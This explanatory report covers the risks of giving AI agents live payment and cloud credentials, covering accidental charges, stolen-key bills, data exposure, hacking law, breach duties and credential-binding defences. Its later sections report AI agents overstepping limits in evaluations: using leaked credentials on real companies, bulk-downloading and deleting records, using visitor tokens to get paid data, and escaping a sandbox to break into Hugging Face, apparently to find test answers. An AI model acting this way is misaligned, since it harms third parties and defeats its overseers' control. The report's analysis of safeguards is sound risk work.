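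An agent can also defeat the protection by accident. Suppose its `charge_customer` tool reports a timeout and the agent calls it again. If the tool makes a new random label for each call, Stripe treats the second call as a new sale, and the customer pays $80 instead of $40. The developer could prevent this by basing the label on the invoice number, so that both calls carry the same label.

Even that protection may last only a day. In the older version of its API, Stripe can delete labels after 24 hours, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted label as new. A nightly test suite that reuses the same labels might therefore charge the same customers every night.

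The label matters less for full refunds, because Stripe rejects a second full refund anyway. But partial refunds can repeat if the agent uses a new label each time. It could refund $10 of a $40 payment four times before Stripe rejected another request.

### Why metered bills are different

Cloud and model providers mostly charge for use, such as an hour of server time or an amount of text from a model. A cloud provider can waive a bill, but it has already used the electricity and machine time, whereas a shop that refunds a customer may get its goods back.

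Most of the publicly known large bills came from theft. METR did not have to pay for its stolen usage because the credits were free (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*). These cases are still useful for understanding tests because providers bill requests the same way whether a thief or the owner's agent sends them.

In one small case, an AI agent rather than a thief may have run up the charges. A Railway customer, targetimports (2026), in *Billing Issue Caused by Railway AI Assistant Deployment Actions*, blames Railway's own AI assistant for a sudden rise in costs. The customer's project had averaged about $17 a month. After the assistant made several deployment changes at once, the project used about $12 on a single day in May, a rate of about $360 a month. This is only the customer's account, and the customer may be wrong about the cause.

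In February 2026, someone stole a small Mexican team's Gemini key and ran up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours. The team normally spent about $180 a month.

```
cost per hour               = $82,314 / 48    ≈  $1,715
time to spend a usual month = $180 / $1,715   ≈  0.1 hours, or 6 minutes
cost of a six-hour delay    = 6 × $1,715      ≈  $10,290
```

The rate probably varied over the two days, but at this average, a developer who went to bed when the theft began would have woken to a bill of over $10,000.

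### Alerts and caps

A budget alert notifies the account holder when spending reaches a chosen amount, but the provider keeps accepting requests. With a spending cap, the provider refuses further requests once spending reaches the limit. Some services also offer quotas, which limit the number of requests per minute or per day. A quota controls cost only roughly, because a request for an image can cost far more than a request for a sentence.

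Billing data lags behind use, so an alert can arrive too late to help. In *I Lost $4,000 on a Google Bill*, Belkin describes how strangers used his marketing company's public Google key after a colleague switched on Gemini in the same project. Google's budget alert reached him hours later, and he now sees such a late alert as only a record of money already spent. He sets his alerts at about 20% of the spending he expects.

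When the Mexican team was billed, Google's customers could set quotas or budget alerts, depending on the product, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Google added spending caps for Gemini projects about a month later, on 16 March 2026. PPC Land's *google finally adds gemini api spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) also connects the change to an August 2025 error in Google's billing system. The error charged developers for images they had never generated, and some received bills of over $70,000.

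A spending cap can also take effect late if it relies on delayed billing data. Suppose a project has a $500 cap and billing data that is an hour old, and a faulty program spends $1,715 an hour. The provider would stop the program after it had spent about $2,200.

The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* describes a customer who said he had set spending caps. In March, he received an email about a $3,000 charge, which was followed five minutes later by another for $5,000. By the time he shut off access, Google had charged his card $10,138, almost all of it for video and image services he had never used. Without knowing which limits he had set, we can't easily tell whether a cap failed or he had set something weaker. Google told him it had found no evidence of fraud and refused to refund him.

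### The Gemini bill

The Mexican team's bill was for text and images generated with Gemini 3 Pro on 11 and 12 February. The team deleted the key, switched off Gemini, replaced its other credentials and asked Google for help. A Google representative cited the company's shared responsibility model. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* explains that under this model, Google secures its cloud infrastructure and the customer secures the keys and applications.

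According to Maruccia, Google had not offered to reduce the bill when the story came out, and the developers feared that even a third of it could bankrupt them. They filed a complaint with the FBI. Neither Maruccia nor Tom's Hardware reports the final outcome, so Google may have reduced the bill later.

It is also unclear how the thief got the key. Some people online claimed that the team had published it on GitHub, while others suspected Google's change to what older keys could do. The developers denied knowingly exposing it. A team that followed Google's old advice to treat a key as public would have a much better case that it was not at fault than a team that leaked a secret.

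### The Railway breach

In October 2026, attackers broke into Railway itself, about six months after an agent used a Railway token to delete the PocketOS database. Railway's customers store keys there for their applications to use. The attackers decrypted the stored settings of up to 100,000 workspaces and searched them for keys to AI services, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

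Railway estimates the unauthorised usage at $740,000. People used the stolen keys to run coding agents and train AI, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. Railway suspects that someone resold the keys, possibly to people training new models on the output of existing ones.

iTnews describes how each provider responded when customers asked for their money back:

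- AWS and Google began refunds under their fraud policies.
- OpenAI and SpaceXSI were reviewing claims one by one.
- OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, enforced the no-refund rule in its terms.
- Anthropic was still in discussions when Railway published its report.

Railway promised to cover whatever the providers didn't refund. Zeabur, a smaller cloud host in Taiwan, also promised compensation after attackers stole its customers' keys, according to the OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026). The OECD summary is AI-generated and doesn't establish whether Zeabur has paid.

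Google's responses to these bills varied. It offered the Mexican team nothing at first, refused the customer with the $10,138 bill, credited Belkin with about 75% of his, and began refunding Railway's customers. This may be because Railway's customers could point to a public report of a break-in, while the others had to persuade Google that someone else had used their keys.

If that explanation is right, a company whose own agent ran up the bill is in a worse position than companies whose keys were stolen. A fraud policy wouldn't apply, so it would have to ask the provider to waive the charges as a favour.

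### What the contracts and the law provide

Stripe's notice of 14 August 2026 makes the account holder responsible for any losses from a compromised key, even if the key leaked through another company's software. This includes losses on connected accounts, which belong to other businesses that take payments through the account holder's platform. In a case like the Railway breach, a shop would therefore be responsible to Stripe for the loss and would have to recover the money from its host. Stripe says the notice supplements its agreements with businesses, and that the agreements take priority if they conflict with it.

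The notice is about people who use a key without permission and doesn't mention tests by the account holder's own staff. But if the shop, rather than Stripe, has to pay for a thief's refunds, it presumably also has to pay for refunds its own agent makes.

The shop's customers are much better protected. In the US, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. For debit cards, the limit under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act depends on how soon the consumer reports the problem. In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive generally requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If someone used a lost or stolen card, the customer normally loses at most €50. The UK has similar rules, with a limit of £35.

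Whether the agent's $40 charge was unauthorised depends on what the customer agreed to when saving the card. A customer who owed the $40 and had agreed to automatic payments may have no claim, even though the agent sent the charge by accident. The customers in the 200-charge example owed nothing, so they would have a clear case. If they complained, their banks would repay them and take the money from Stripe, which would take it from the shop.

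The law protects the shop's own money less than a consumer's. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers only consumers' accounts. The EU directive lets payment companies and their business customers agree to drop several protections, including the €50 limit. UK rules don't allow this for the smallest businesses, so a very small British shop may keep the same protections as a consumer.

Even those protections cover only payments that the account holder didn't authorise. The engineer gave her agent the key and told it to handle the shop's billing, so the shop would have trouble arguing that it hadn't authorised the agent's refunds. But a cloud customer has agreed to pay for use of the account, so a dispute over a cloud bill is mainly about whether the contract covers use that the customer never intended.

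### Whether the account holder should pay

The main argument for making account holders pay is that they control the key. Stripe can't see how a business stores its keys or which employees have them, and even Stripe's staff can't access the keys. The shop's engineer could have avoided her accident by spending a few minutes creating a test key. If Stripe covered such losses, businesses would have less reason to take that precaution, and those that did would pay higher fees to help cover the losses of those that didn't.

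Refunds for misuse would also invite false claims. A company that regretted a large bill could say someone had stolen its key, and the provider would struggle to disprove this from the key alone.

The main counterargument is that only the service can see the requests as they arrive and stop them. After a stranger got the Mexican team's key, the team had to wait for billing data while Google processed every request. Maruccia reports that one of the developers called the jump in spending "obvious abuse" and argued that providers should pause such an account until the customer confirms the use. A provider that charges full price for stolen usage also has little financial reason to build an automatic stop.

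An automatic pause can also be triggered by a false alarm. It could take a small company's app offline on the day it became popular, or stop an organiser who had cancelled a concert from refunding thousands of tickets.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers business bank transfers in the US, offers a compromise. A business usually bears the loss from a fraudulent payment order if its bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A court can therefore examine whether the bank's checks were good enough, whereas Stripe's notice assigns the loss regardless of whether Stripe could have stopped it.

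The two arguments apply to different parts of a bill, because the account holder is usually best placed to prevent misuse from starting and the service is best placed to stop the charges from climbing. A contract could divide the loss by making the customer pay for at most ten times its usual monthly use unless it had approved more in advance. The Mexican team would then have owed $1,800, and Google would have absorbed the other $80,514, which would have given it a good reason to pause the account on the first day. A growing company could avoid the pause by approving a higher limit.

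A rule like this would do little for the shop in the earlier examples. Its $40 charge and $350 in fees are well within what a small business normally spends or takes in, so the shop would still pay under almost any way of dividing the loss.

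## Access to data with a live key

Before the shop's agent charged anyone, it requested a list of customers from the payment processor. Refunding the $40 can't undo that disclosure, because the processor's reply put the customers' names and email addresses into the agent's input, and from there they went into whatever records the test keeps.

### What a read leaves behind

A mistaken charge tends to attract attention because it appears on the customer's statement and in the shop's balance, but a request that only reads data, such as a customer's address, changes neither. An engineer who suspected a problem could look for the request in Stripe's API logs. But no customer will complain about it, and Stripe doesn't charge for reading records, so there is no unusual bill to investigate.

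The data can also travel further than the engineer expects. Unless the model runs on the shop's own machines, the agent's software has to send the customer list to the model provider. The software usually resends the whole conversation at every step, so a list that arrives at the start of a 50-step test may go to the provider about 50 times. It may also save the list in a transcript, which engineers open to find out why a test failed.

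To limit the damage, the shop would have to find and delete every copy. If other companies held copies, it would have to take their word that they had deleted them.

### The Stripe merchant data

A theft that became public in August 2026 gives an idea of how much data someone can access with payment keys. No AI agent is known to have been involved.

On 18 August, a seller using the name Satanic posted data from Stripe merchants on a criminal forum. According to CybersecAsia's *Live API keys expose 688,363 Stripe customer records across 42 countries* (2026), the data came from 659 merchant accounts and included 650 live secret keys and an estimated 688,363 customer records. Someone had obtained the merchants' keys and, without breaking into Stripe, used them to send ordinary API requests, which Stripe answered.

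Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, reports 669 vendors and 1,033 keys in InfoStealers' *Analyzing Stripe Vendors Breach*. These totals differ from CybersecAsia's, but both accounts almost certainly describe the same release. Hudson Rock's totals match what the seller advertised, while CybersecAsia's seem to come from a count of the files. Some merchants may have had several keys, and the seller may have included keys that weren't live secret ones, but neither account explains the gap. Hudson Rock could identify only 323 businesses by their web domains, because many merchants had registered with personal email addresses.

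The seller also told Hudson Rock that he had about 20,000 roughly similar keys in total and would release them in batches. This is only the seller's claim, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate. Hudson Rock thinks the size of the download supports it, since the post advertised 33 GB and the file was only 2.37 GB. This is weak support because customer records are mostly text, which can compress to less than a tenth of its size, so the small file could contain everything advertised. CybersecAsia gives the size of the data as about 35 GB, which matches the advertised 33 GB if the seller was counting in the slightly larger units that many computers use.

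The 650 keys were live in the sense that they had the prefix for real accounts. The prefix doesn't establish that they still worked on 18 August. The newest records dated from June, so some merchants may have replaced their keys in the meantime.

Accounts averaged about 1,045 customer records each, but one merchant had over 22,000. Stripe returns up to 100 customers per request, so a program could copy that merchant's whole list in about 220 requests.

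Some of the files contained home addresses, IP addresses and purchase histories. They also contained links to invoices, and when Hudson Rock opened one, it showed the last four digits of the customer's card. A transcript with such a link can therefore expose data that isn't in its text.

The shop's engineer gave her agent the same kind of key. To charge a customer for one invoice, the agent needed only that customer's record, but the key would have let it read every customer's record.

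### Records in the evaluation incidents

In July, Anthropic reported that during its hacking evaluations, Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found. In September, it added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which was in the first report.

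The Mythos 5 incident is closer to the shop's accident in one respect. The model logged in to the security company's database with the company's own leaked credentials, so the login passed the database's checks.

The affected companies learned of the incidents from Anthropic. The earliest of the three in the July report dated from April, and Anthropic notified the companies on 27 July. Anthropic took about seven months to find the fourth. It had started looking because OpenAI disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's own models, so without that disclosure the companies might have waited much longer to find out.

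Anthropic could reconstruct what happened because it had kept the transcripts. Deleting transcripts quickly protects the people whose data is in them, but it also destroys what may be the only good record of which data the agent took. Keeping them means more people will read them. Anthropic has given METR access to the transcripts for its investigation and published a redacted version of the one from Mythos 5. In July it said it couldn't release others because it had to protect the organisations involved.

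A reasonable compromise would be to keep transcripts for a fixed period, strictly limit who can read them, and check them for real data before anyone shares them. The check could miss some of it, but it would probably catch a customer list.

### Tokens that websites give to every visitor

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed two cases in which Claude Mythos 5 used credentials that public websites give their visitors. Search Engine Journal describes both. In an evaluation, the model took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, and used them to query the map's server directly. In the other case, a researcher at Anthropic was using the model for work when it found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor a token, and it used one to query the agency's database. The data in both cases was public but normally available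 only for a fee.

One can argue that Claude had permission. The map's owner sends the token to anyone who opens the page, and each visitor's browser uses it to request data from the same server. Claude didn't steal the token or guess a password. Programmers often look at a web page's requests and send similar ones themselves, and few would call that breaking in.

But the agencies issued the tokens so that their pages would work, and they charged for the data Claude obtained. A visitor who knows about the fee knows that the owner hasn't agreed to give the data away, even though the server will supply it. An agent in that position should ask the person it works for whether to pay. The argument that Claude had permission would be much stronger if the agencies had charged nothing and Claude had requested only what the page displays anyway.

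The harm was small in both cases, since anyone could have bought the data. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) reports that the White House called the incidents Anthropic disclosed "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". That statement covered everything in the disclosure, including a false tip to the police about a homicide, so it is poor evidence of what officials thought about the tokens.

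Only one of the two cases was a test, but the servers received a valid token in both and could not distinguish between them.

### Whether a working key makes access lawful

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and obtains information by doing so.

The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia took money to look up a licence plate in a police database, using his own login and breaking his department's rules. The Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain that information from the database, even for a bad reason. The Court compared the question to whether a gate is up or down. It left open whether only technical barriers count as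 gates or contracts and policies can too.

On this reading, the purpose of a request has as little effect on whether it breaks the federal law as on whether a payment processor accepts it. If the shop's engineer is entitled to see customer records, she probably doesn't break this law by reading them for a test.

Van Buren's login was his own, though, and courts have treated other people's credentials differently:

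- In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), former employees of a recruitment firm got into its database with the login of someone who still worked there and had lent it willingly. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a conviction because the firm had withdrawn the former employees' access.
- In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had let another company act through their Facebook accounts. The same court held that this permission stopped being enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out.
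- In *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025), an employee who was at home ill asked a colleague to log in as her and send her a file. The Third Circuit found no violation, although the two had broken the firm's rules on passwords.

A working credential therefore doesn't settle whether access is authorised. Courts also consider who had the right to allow the access and whether they had withdrawn permission. An outsider who found the shop's key on a web page and used it would probably be acting without authorisation, while the shop's own engineer wouldn't be.

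It is less clear whether using the public tokens counts as unauthorized access. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit concluded that collecting data from pages open to everyone probably isn't access "without authorization". The same reasoning might apply to a token that every visitor receives, since it does little to keep anyone out. The agencies could reply that the fee was the barrier and the model bypassed it.

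In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to gain access to data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control it or has consent "to access of the kind in question" from someone who is. In a 1999 case about extraditing a man named Allison to the US, an American Express employee could open any customer's account on her computer but had permission to open only the ones assigned to her. The House of Lords held that her access to the other accounts was unauthorised.

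British law thus gives less weight to what a credential can technically do. It is less clear how much the user's purpose matters. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), the High Court sided with two police officers who had obtained vehicle records for private reasons, but the House of Lords later criticised some of the court's reasoning.

### Whose intent counts when an agent acts

These offences require a particular state of mind, and courts have so far applied them to people and companies. No one can prosecute the agent, so a prosecutor would have to show what the engineer or her employer intended.

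Suppose an engineer gives her agent a key that she believes opens a test database, but the key opens another company's real one. She intended to access a computer, but she thought she had permission. In the UK, unauthorised access is an offence only if the person knows that the access is unauthorised, and she doesn't. In the US, her mistake would make it hard to show that she intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation.

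Responsibility is harder to assign when the operator tells the agent to hack something. In Anthropic's evaluations, the operator intended an attack on a fictional company in an environment built for the purpose, but the models chose real targets. If a person hired someone to break into her own office and he broke into the neighbour's, a court would ask what she had told him and what she knew about him. The same questions seem sensible here. A company that ran such a test in January 2026 could say that it hadn't expected this, but several public incidents since then have made that much harder to say.

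Even so, expecting that something might happen isn't the same as intending it. The US and UK both have offences that cover reckless damage, which could matter when an agent deletes records. But the US offence still requires intentional unauthorised access, and the UK offence requires knowledge that the act was unauthorised. Civil claims such as negligence are likely to fit these accidents better than criminal charges.

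### The Hugging Face break-in and the lawsuits

The first lawsuits concern the incident that prompted Anthropic's review. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking for the answers to their test.

OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face found that one flaw in its software had exposed files containing credentials, and that another had let the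 agents run code on a production machine. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to hacking tests.

Unlike the companies in Anthropic's incidents, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, as KQED reports. An attack by hundreds of agents over two and a half days is easier to notice than a few hundred rows being copied from a database.

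California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices and letting agents access other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large.

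The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. In one case from June, an agent allegedly hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state says OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government sites. The more than 80 cases were not necessarily all break-ins, since OpenAI could lose control of an agent without the agent attacking anyone.

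Press accounts of the complaint present the stolen credentials as a detail of the break-in, not as a separate allegation. The state's case is about safeguards, monitoring and honesty. This may suit the state, because it can probably win on either claim without proving that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to break in.

The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, and the court-ordered changes would matter far more.

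OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that the company has briefed the attorney general's office several times. No court has ruled on the allegations.

An earlier suit is more likely to test the question of intent. In late September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the same Unfair Competition Law, arguing that the company violated California's anti-hacking act. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) describes the act as prohibiting intentional access without authorisation. The nonprofit wasn't a victim of the hack, and its founder says he acted after Hugging Face indicated it wouldn't sue. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

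The Californian act may also reach further than the federal one. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that someone with a valid login can violate the Californian act by knowingly accessing a computer and then taking data without permission. If courts keep to that reading, a working key is a weaker defence under that act than under the federal one after *Van Buren*.

### When a test becomes a notifiable breach

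Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an accident can count as a personal data breach. The regulation defines a breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. The company responsible for the data must report the breach to a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. The UK has kept much the same rules.

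Whether the shop's test would qualify depends on who was allowed to see the data and where it went.

| What the agent did | Is it a breach? | Who has to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shop's customer list for an engineer who may see it, using a model provider with a proper data-processing contract | Probably not | Nobody |
| Did the same for a contractor who had no permission to see the list | Yes, unauthorised access | The shop, unless a risk is unlikely |
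| Deleted customer records that the shop can't restore | Yes, loss of data | The shop, unless a risk is unlikely |
| Read another company's customer records | Yes, at the other company | The other company, unless a risk is unlikely |

The first case could still violate the GDPR. Companies must collect personal data for stated purposes and use no more of it than they need, and a shop would struggle to explain why a billing test needed every customer's address when made-up addresses would have worked. But breaking those rules doesn't by itself trigger the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach.

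In the last case, the duty falls on a company that did nothing during the test and may not know about it. European regulators treat a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If the GDPR applied to the companies in Anthropic's July report, their 72 hours to notify the regulator would have started around the time Anthropic contacted them, up to three months after the agents read the data.

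The GDPR doesn't clearly require the agent's operator to warn the other company, although an operator that keeps the data in its transcripts may take on duties of its own. The White House said in October that it now requires AI companies to notify affected parties about security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary.

US states have their own breach laws, which are often narrower. California's mainly covers names combined with sensitive details such as social security numbers, so a list of names and email addresses usually wouldn't qualify. The law also exempts data that an employee or agent of a business acquires in good faith for the business's purposes, as long as no unauthorised disclosure follows. Legislators had people and companies in mind when they wrote "agent", but the shop's engineer could rely on "employee".

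In practice, it is hard for the shop to tell which of these cases applies. It has 72 hours to find out which records the agent read, who has opened the transcript since, and whether the model provider kept a copy, so it should secure the transcript before anyone cleans up after the test.

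## Credentials tied to a place, a purpose or a limit

An ordinary live key works from any machine and for anything the account allows. Account holders can often replace it with a credential that works only from certain machines, only for a specific job, or only up to a set limit. The shop's engineer could still copy such a credential into her container, but the payment processor might then refuse the $40 charge.

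### Keys tied to a network address

Stripe lets account holders list the IP addresses that may use a secret or restricted key. According to QuotaGuard's *Stripe IP Restrictions*, a request from any other address fails with an error, and the list accepts only IPv4 addresses, the older format. QuotaGuard sells fixed IP addresses to companies that need them for such lists.

With an allowlist, Stripe has a record of the addresses the shop's real requests should come from. Stripe would refuse the charge if the engineer ran her container on a laptop at home, but would accept it if she ran the container on the website's own server, because a container's traffic normally carries its host's address. Stripe would also accept a test's charge at a company that sends all its traffic through one gateway. For the allowlist to separate tests from sales, the shop has to give its tests a different outgoing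 address.

AWS lets account holders set finer controls by writing conditions into their permission policies. A policy can block any request from outside the company's offices and its private networks at AWS. In an example from AWS, a developer gets temporary credentials at work, then continues working from a coffee shop while the credentials are still valid. Under such a policy, her requests from the coffee shop would fail.

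Programs on a private AWS network can reach AWS services through a private connection called a virtual private cloud (VPC) endpoint. In August 2025, AWS introduced policy conditions that check which account or organisation owns the endpoint (AWS, 2025). Suppose the shop keeps its website and its tests in two accounts of the same organisation, and the engineer copies the website's temporary credentials into the test account. Her agent's requests through the test account's endpoint succeed if the policy accepts any endpoint in the organisation, but fail if it accepts only the website account's endpoints.

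AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be used from* describes a stricter policy that ties temporary credentials to a single server. When AWS issues credentials to a virtual server, it also records the server's network and private address. The policy compares both with the source of each request and refuses the request if either differs, whereas GuardDuty only raises an alert. Checking the address alone would be unsafe, because private addresses repeat across networks and a test server could have the same one as the website.

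These policies can easily block legitimate requests. The single-server policy blocks every request that doesn't pass through a VPC endpoint, including requests to AWS services that don't have one. Address rules can also block AWS's own requests. For example, AWS describes how a rule that allows decryption only from listed addresses prevents EC2 from decrypting a virtual server's disk, because EC2's request comes from an unlisted address. AWS therefore recommends network limits only for the identities at highest risk of misuse, such as those whose credentials a developer could copy from a server.

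An agent on the right server passes all of these checks, whatever it asks for. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* similarly says that customers still need detailed permissions inside the perimeter.

### Tokens that need a second key

A sender-constrained credential works only if the sender also proves that it holds a private key. Two OAuth standards describe how to do this.

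The older one uses mutual TLS. TLS encrypts web connections, and normally only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. With mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) specifies how a service ties a token to the client's certificate. If the token later arrives over a connection with a different certificate, the service must reject it.

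The service has to plan for this because it requests the certificate while the connection is opening, before any token arrives. Campbell and colleagues expect many services to either require certificates from every client or run a separate address for clients that use them. The protection fails if the certificate and private key are ordinary files in the settings folder and the engineer copies the whole folder into her container.

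The newer standard, DPoP (short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession), puts the proof in each request instead of the connection. This suits apps that run in a browser, where client certificates are awkward to use. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out the exchange. If the shop's processor supported DPoP, a refund from the website would work like this:

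1. The website's server creates a private key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to check them.
2. The server asks for a token and attaches a proof, a short signed message that includes the public key.
3. The processor checks the signature and issues a token tied to that public key.
4. To request the refund, the server writes a new proof for that one request and signs it with the private key.
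5. The processor compares the proof with the request and the token, and makes the refund only if they match.

The proof in step 4 would contain roughly this:

```
method       POST
address      the processor's refunds address
created      14:02:07
proof ID     a random code, new for every request
token hash   a hash of the token
public key   the server's public key
signature    made with the server's private key
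```

The processor checks that the method and address in the proof match the request, that the proof is recent, and that the hash matches the token. It also checks that the public key is the one it tied the token to. It can keep a list of proof IDs and refuse repeats, though Fett and colleagues note that this isn't always feasible when several servers handle requests without sharing records.

If the engineer copies only the token into her container, the agent could still create its own key pair and sign a proof. But its public key wouldn't match the one tied to the token, so the refund would fail.

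If the agent runs on the website's server and can run the same code as the website, it can produce a proof the way the website does, and the refund succeeds. If the shop kept the private key in a security chip that signs messages without revealing the key, the agent couldn't copy the key but could still have the chip sign its requests. Fett and colleagues warn that DPoP's security is no longer guaranteed once an adversary can run code in the client's environment. The same problem arises with an agent under test, even though it isn't an adversary, because the processor can't distinguish its proofs from the website's.

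A person can also deliberately get around a credential's tie to one machine. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who makes proofs with future timestamps on a work computer and uses them later on another computer. A service can prevent this by issuing unpredictable codes and requiring each proof to include a recent one.

A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the amount, so the same proof would match a refund of $4 or $40. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect the rest of the request. AWS's signatures do cover the body.

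### Separate accounts and named jobs

A service can only roughly infer a request's purpose from the machine that sent it. An account holder can mark requests as tests most reliably by using a separate account for them. For new integrations, Stripe recommends a separate sandbox with its own test keys. A separate test account at a cloud provider works similarly.

That separation fails if someone opens a path between the accounts. Engineers often want realistic data for tests, and the safe way to supply it is to copy some records and remove the personal details. Giving the test account permission to read the production database is quicker, but it would let an agent in that account read real customers' records without holding a production key.

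Workload identity gives each program or automated job its own identity instead of a shared key. For example, GitHub and AWS can be set up so that when a job starts, GitHub issues it a signed statement naming the code repository, the branch and, if the company has set one, the environment the job is for. The job sends this statement to AWS, which checks it against a rule the account holder wrote and, if it matches, returns temporary credentials that typically last an hour.

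The shop could write one rule that gives its billing tests access to the test account and another that gives its website releases access to production. AWS could then check which job made a request, and the shop would not need to keep a long-lived key in a settings file where an agent could find it. But if the production rule accepted any job from the shop's repository, the billing tests could get production credentials too. An agent that an engineer starts on her laptop may not have a job identity, and will often use her identity instead.

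### Signed agents and payment mandates

Several newer schemes identify agents to the websites they visit. In Web Bot Auth, the company that runs an agent publishes a public key, and the agent's software signs each request with the matching private key. A website can then confirm which company's agent sent the request. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on the idea in 2025, and OpenAI has signed requests from its ChatGPT agent this way.

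Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature and adds a label for whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. This label is unusually close to a statement of purpose, but neither value means "test".

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, focuses on what the buyer agreed to. The buyer signs a mandate, a digital document that authorises the agent to make a purchase. One kind of mandate sets conditions in advance, such as a product and a maximum price, and another approves a specific basket and price. The seller and the payment companies can check the signature if anyone disputes the purchase.

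All of these schemes are mainly for agents that visit websites or buy things, but the shop's agent worked for the seller. A processor could require a mandate from the customer whenever an agent makes a charge, and that rule would have blocked the $40 charge if the processor had known an agent was making it. But the agent had the website's key, so the processor had no reason to think an agent was involved.

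A mandate can also be valid in a test. If a developer signs one for her own card to test her shopping agent, the seller receives a properly authorised order and ships the goods.

More than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, endorsed AP2 when Google launched it. There seems to be no public count of payments that carry an AP2 mandate or a Visa agent signature, so it is hard to say how much either scheme is used.

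### A header that says "test"

A much simpler idea is for services to agree on a header that means "this is a test". Like any stated purpose, the header would help only if the sender was honest and had set up the software correctly.

The header would also be risky if it could turn a live request into a simulated one. If a developer left it on when the shop's website went live, the processor would simulate every sale, and the shop would ship goods nobody had paid for.

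A safer rule would be to refuse any request that combines the header with a live key. The shop could have its test network add the header to all outgoing requests, so that its presence wouldn't depend on the settings of the software under test. This would have stopped the engineer's $40 charge. But the equipment that adds the header would have to decrypt the traffic first, which some companies would rightly be reluctant to allow. The rule also wouldn't protect a test that runs outside the test network.

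Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) draws a similar distinction for instructions to agents. It advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A misconfigured network could make the second sentence false, but the agent could still follow the first.

### Permissions on a restricted key

A service enforces a limit by rejecting any request that would exceed it. Unlike the designs above, this doesn't require the service to identify a request's origin or purpose.

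Stripe's *Restricted API keys* recommends restricted keys over unrestricted ones, especially for AI agents. For each type of data or action, the account holder chooses no access (the default), read access or write access. GET requests need read access, while POST and DELETE requests need write access. Creating a charge or a refund takes a POST request, so a read-only key can't do either.

An agent with a read-only key that covers customer records can still copy the whole customer list. Write access also includes read access. Stripe sets permissions by type of record, so a key that can charge a customer with an unpaid invoice can charge every other customer too.

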